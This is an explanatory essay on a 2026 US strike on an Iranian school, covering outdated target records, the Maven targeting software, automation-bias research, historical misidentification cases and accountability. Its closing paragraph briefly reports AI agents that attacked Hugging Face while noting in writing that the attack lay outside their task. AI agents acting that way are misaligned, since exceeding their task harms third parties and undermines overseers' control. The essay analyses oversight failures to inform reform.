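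The military had two target databases, MIDB and its replacement, MARS. Both displayed warnings that the information on Iranian targets was out of date and needed checking before use. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets. Analysts short of time updated the most threatening ones first, such as mobile missile launchers and aircraft, and had not reached many of the others when the war began.

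Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System then included the school site among those it recommended for the first day. Maven is targeting software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. A user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the weapons available nearby and order the strike, all in one program, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Bloomberg also reported that the software had cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

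Maven also contains Anthropic's language model Claude, and accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says language models have a smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents for the larger system. Defense One (2026) similarly warns against assuming that Claude ran the operation.

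People still had to approve the strike. Albergotti's sources say that military lawyers examine the standing target list and that reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who saw something odd could request a software comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that do this work by 90%.

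The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles probably hit where they were aimed. In James Reason's terms, that makes the strike a mistake in the plan rather than a slip in carrying it out. If CNN's sources are right, it also resulted from a violation, because commanders knew that the records needed checking and went ahead anyway. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone wanted to hit a school.

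### How the explanation changed

In March, officials told the New York Times that human error was a probable cause of the strike on an Iranian school and AI an unlikely one, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that also pointed to an intelligence error on the target list. The strongest claim was in Albergotti's headline, which blamed humans and not AI.

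CNN's reports in July shifted the blame from the analysts who had kept an old record to the commanders who had used it despite the warnings. Bloomberg reported in September that some Central Command staff had trusted the Maven software's recommendations too much, according to people involved in the unreleased Pentagon inquiry.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Analysts can leave a record out of date, commanders can ignore a warning about it, and officers can then trust a recommendation based on it. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, it was misleading to say in March that AI was not to blame. "Too much confidence" also implies that officers would have acted differently otherwise. The best evidence for it would be that the same officers checked targets more carefully when a person had proposed them, and nobody has published such a comparison.

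A fuller review might have helped. After an important strike, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally complete a third stage of damage assessment using all the available intelligence. CNN reported that nobody had ordered one for the school strike by early July. One official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats another source's explanation that the Pentagon wanted to avoid what happened in 2025, when a third-stage assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost the job. Scott Sagan found the same obstacle to learning from nuclear near misses.

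### Would better AI have prevented it?

Albergotti's sources think AI would probably have caught the error. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and comparing satellite images would have revealed the new walls and entrance. Current AI systems can search such listings and compare such images.

But an analyst had found out about the school years earlier, so finding out about it was not the hard part. A better model that read only the target database would still have identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, as Maven apparently did. To correct the error, it would have needed access to the analyst's note, recent images or the internet. A system with too little access could therefore recommend a school as a target, though people usually worry about systems having too much.

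A cleverer program would also have needed some power to stop the strike, because commanders overrode the warnings that the databases already displayed. It might only have given them another warning to override, although "this building appears to be a school" is harder to dismiss than a notice that thousands of records are old. The military could instead have built the software to refuse any fixed target whose record nobody had checked in the past year, which would only require the software to check a date. This rule would have delayed some strikes on real military sites, and commanders in a hurry might have demanded a way around it.

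Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could work well if the checking system uses different information from the system that recommends targets, because errors in a shared database would affect both.

People who doubt that AI would have helped often cite figures on Maven's accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in bad conditions. These figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article, which described how well soldiers and software in one Army corps could recognize a tank. They are too old to describe Maven in 2026. More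 importantly, they measure object recognition, which was not what failed in the school strike. Software that recognized every tank could still have recommended the school, because the error was in the record's description of a building whose location everybody knew.

### Would slower people have prevented it?

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

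Slower targeting alone is a poor safeguard. The label on the school remained in place for about ten years, mostly in peacetime, when nobody had to hurry. Earlier strikes also went wrong without Maven setting the pace. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls the October 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the military's list of places not to hit, but the crew had taken off without it. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after operators had watched the driver of a car for about eight hours and mistaken an aid worker's errands for preparations for an attack.

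More time spent checking the target might well have saved the school, though. Suppose one analyst needs half an hour to compare recent images of a site and search for its name. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift. Half an hour is a guess, but even if the true figure were several times higher, a military with thousands of analysts could manage it. A school doesn't move, so analysts could have checked the site weeks before the war, or commanders could have delayed striking it until someone had.

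Speed can also increase the number of errors even if the error rate does not rise. If software halves the share of wrong targets but lets an army attack ten times as many targets, the army will hit five times as many wrong ones. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If he is right, many of the extra strikes bring risk without much benefit.

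Nobody can calculate the error rate for the Iran war. Journalists know about Minab because so many children died there, but no independent body has checked what the other 13,000 targets were. There is a little evidence from an earlier campaign in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced early military AI there, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The comparison can't show that AI caused the rise, because President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

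### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military planes also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain fired about seven minutes after takeoff.

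Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which led people to interpret what they saw as the attack they feared. They found that Aegis had worked as intended. But the large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small screen and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. A better display might have prevented the misreading, much as showing the speed of descent as a larger number helped Airbus after the crash near Strasbourg.

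During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense crews trusted a system that mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss noted that Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the system".

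That training suited a sky full of enemy missiles, but over Iraq friendly planes far outnumbered them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had recognized every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms and nine true ones. Even with that low error rate, an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong 82% of the time.

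Operators in both the Vincennes and Patriot cases needed some way to tell when the machine was right. An order simply to trust it more would have prevented the Vincennes shootdown but made the Patriot shootdowns more likely, and an order to trust it less would have done the reverse.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the Patriot crews' error "automation bias," the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should cast doubt on it. Researchers can measure it better in experiments than in battles because they know the right answer and can decide when the machine will be wrong.

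The best-known early experiment is by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation and gave half of the students a computer aid that announced important events. They told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had no aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

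Professionals as well as students can do badly at this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false message about an engine fire, while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none, so they would have told an investigator that they had checked.

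Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms for signs of cancer and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
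| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only with a well-functioning system would not learn which of them could catch its errors.

In the study closest to targeting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were somewhat wary of it. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. Few of the participants were soldiers, and the task did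 not involve firing weapons.

People may also defer to other people as much as they defer to machines. In the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared how closely participants followed the same advice when it came from an algorithm and from a human expert. In three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, they found no greater deference to the algorithm. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm in the Dutch benefits system, which may have made them warier of algorithms.

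This complicates the claim that officers relied too much on AI in the Minab case. The officers who trusted Maven were also trusting a label that human analysts had written and their own organization had stored for years. They might have believed a printed list just as readily. If so, removing the software would reduce the number of targets but do little to make officers check each one.

### What a signature shows

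Officials often answer worries about military AI by saying that a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. He is probably right, but that person could have made it without examining the evidence.

Suppose that one proposed target in 100 is wrong, and that three reviewers approve every good target but differ in how many wrong ones they catch:

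| Wrong targets caught | Targets approved | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| None | 100% | 1% |

A careful reviewer who makes the target list ten times safer still approves 99.1% of targets. An auditor with a week's records might not be able to tell this reviewer from one who approves every target without looking and adds nothing. Requiring a second signature has the same weakness, as with any two-person rule, if the second person signs because the first one did.

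The time spent on each target is a better clue. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That is too little time to check whether the system had marked the right person. One officer described himself as a "stamp of approval". The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

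An army could measure human judgment directly by adding known false targets to the list in exercises, such as a hospital with an old military label, and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airports already test baggage screeners this way by inserting fake images of weapons into their X-ray displays. The count would give the army a catch rate, which is the number that separates the reviewers in the table. The exercises would also show how that rate falls as the list gets longer. Critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

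Even a diligent reviewer can judge only the information on the screen. Albergotti points out that someone with outdated information and no older images for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the Minab target. Such a reviewer could consider the target carefully and approve it in good faith, yet add almost no protection against error.

### Who answers for it

Everyone involved in the Minab strike could plausibly blame someone else. The analysts who kept the record could say that commanders had ignored its warnings. The commanders could say that Pentagon leaders had demanded targets faster than anyone could check them. Those leaders could blame the analysts, and Palantir could say that its software relied on the military's own data. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers, which is probably true but also makes it easier for people in each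 layer to avoid blame.

Kate Crawford, a scholar who studies the social effects of AI, calls this kind of thing "accountability laundering". Criminals launder money by passing it through so many businesses that nobody can trace it to the crime. Blame can become just as hard to trace when a decision passes through databases, software and approvals. The software makes this easier because people can blame it without being contradicted.

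Blame can also fall on one person who could have done little to prevent the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour would be an example. Punishing that officer might satisfy the public, but the next officer would have to review the same list just as fast.

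The law of war requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) explains. A database warning and a known shortage of checkers make it hard to argue that nothing more was feasible. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its report is not binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. Convicting an individual would be much harder, since criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, and each person in a long chain may have known only part of what was wrong.

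Crootof, a law professor, puts the responsibility on the Pentagon rather than on AI. In 2016 she proposed that states pay for serious harm done by their autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. The same rule could cover strikes like the one in Minab, where people and software acted together. Families would not have to prove which part of the process had failed, and a government that had to pay for every error would have a reason to keep its records up to date. But money is a weak deterrent for a rich country at war, and a government that denies a strike may not pay for it.

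People with more authority inside the organization should also bear more responsibility. Those who decided how many targets to attack, how many specialists to dismiss and whether old records could be used had more influence over the outcome than whoever gave the last approval. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's office for overseeing its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month of the strike.

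The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to saying that AI models "go rogue". The phrase suggests a creature that has escaped control, which draws attention away from whoever chose its task and gave it access. It doesn't fit Maven, which seems to have recommended a site that the military's own records listed as a legitimate target. It fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face better, since many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on. METR was right to investigate what they were trying to do, whatever we call their behavior. But OpenAI had set them impossible tasks and failed to isolate them, and it would be responsible for both even if "rogue" were the right word for every agent.
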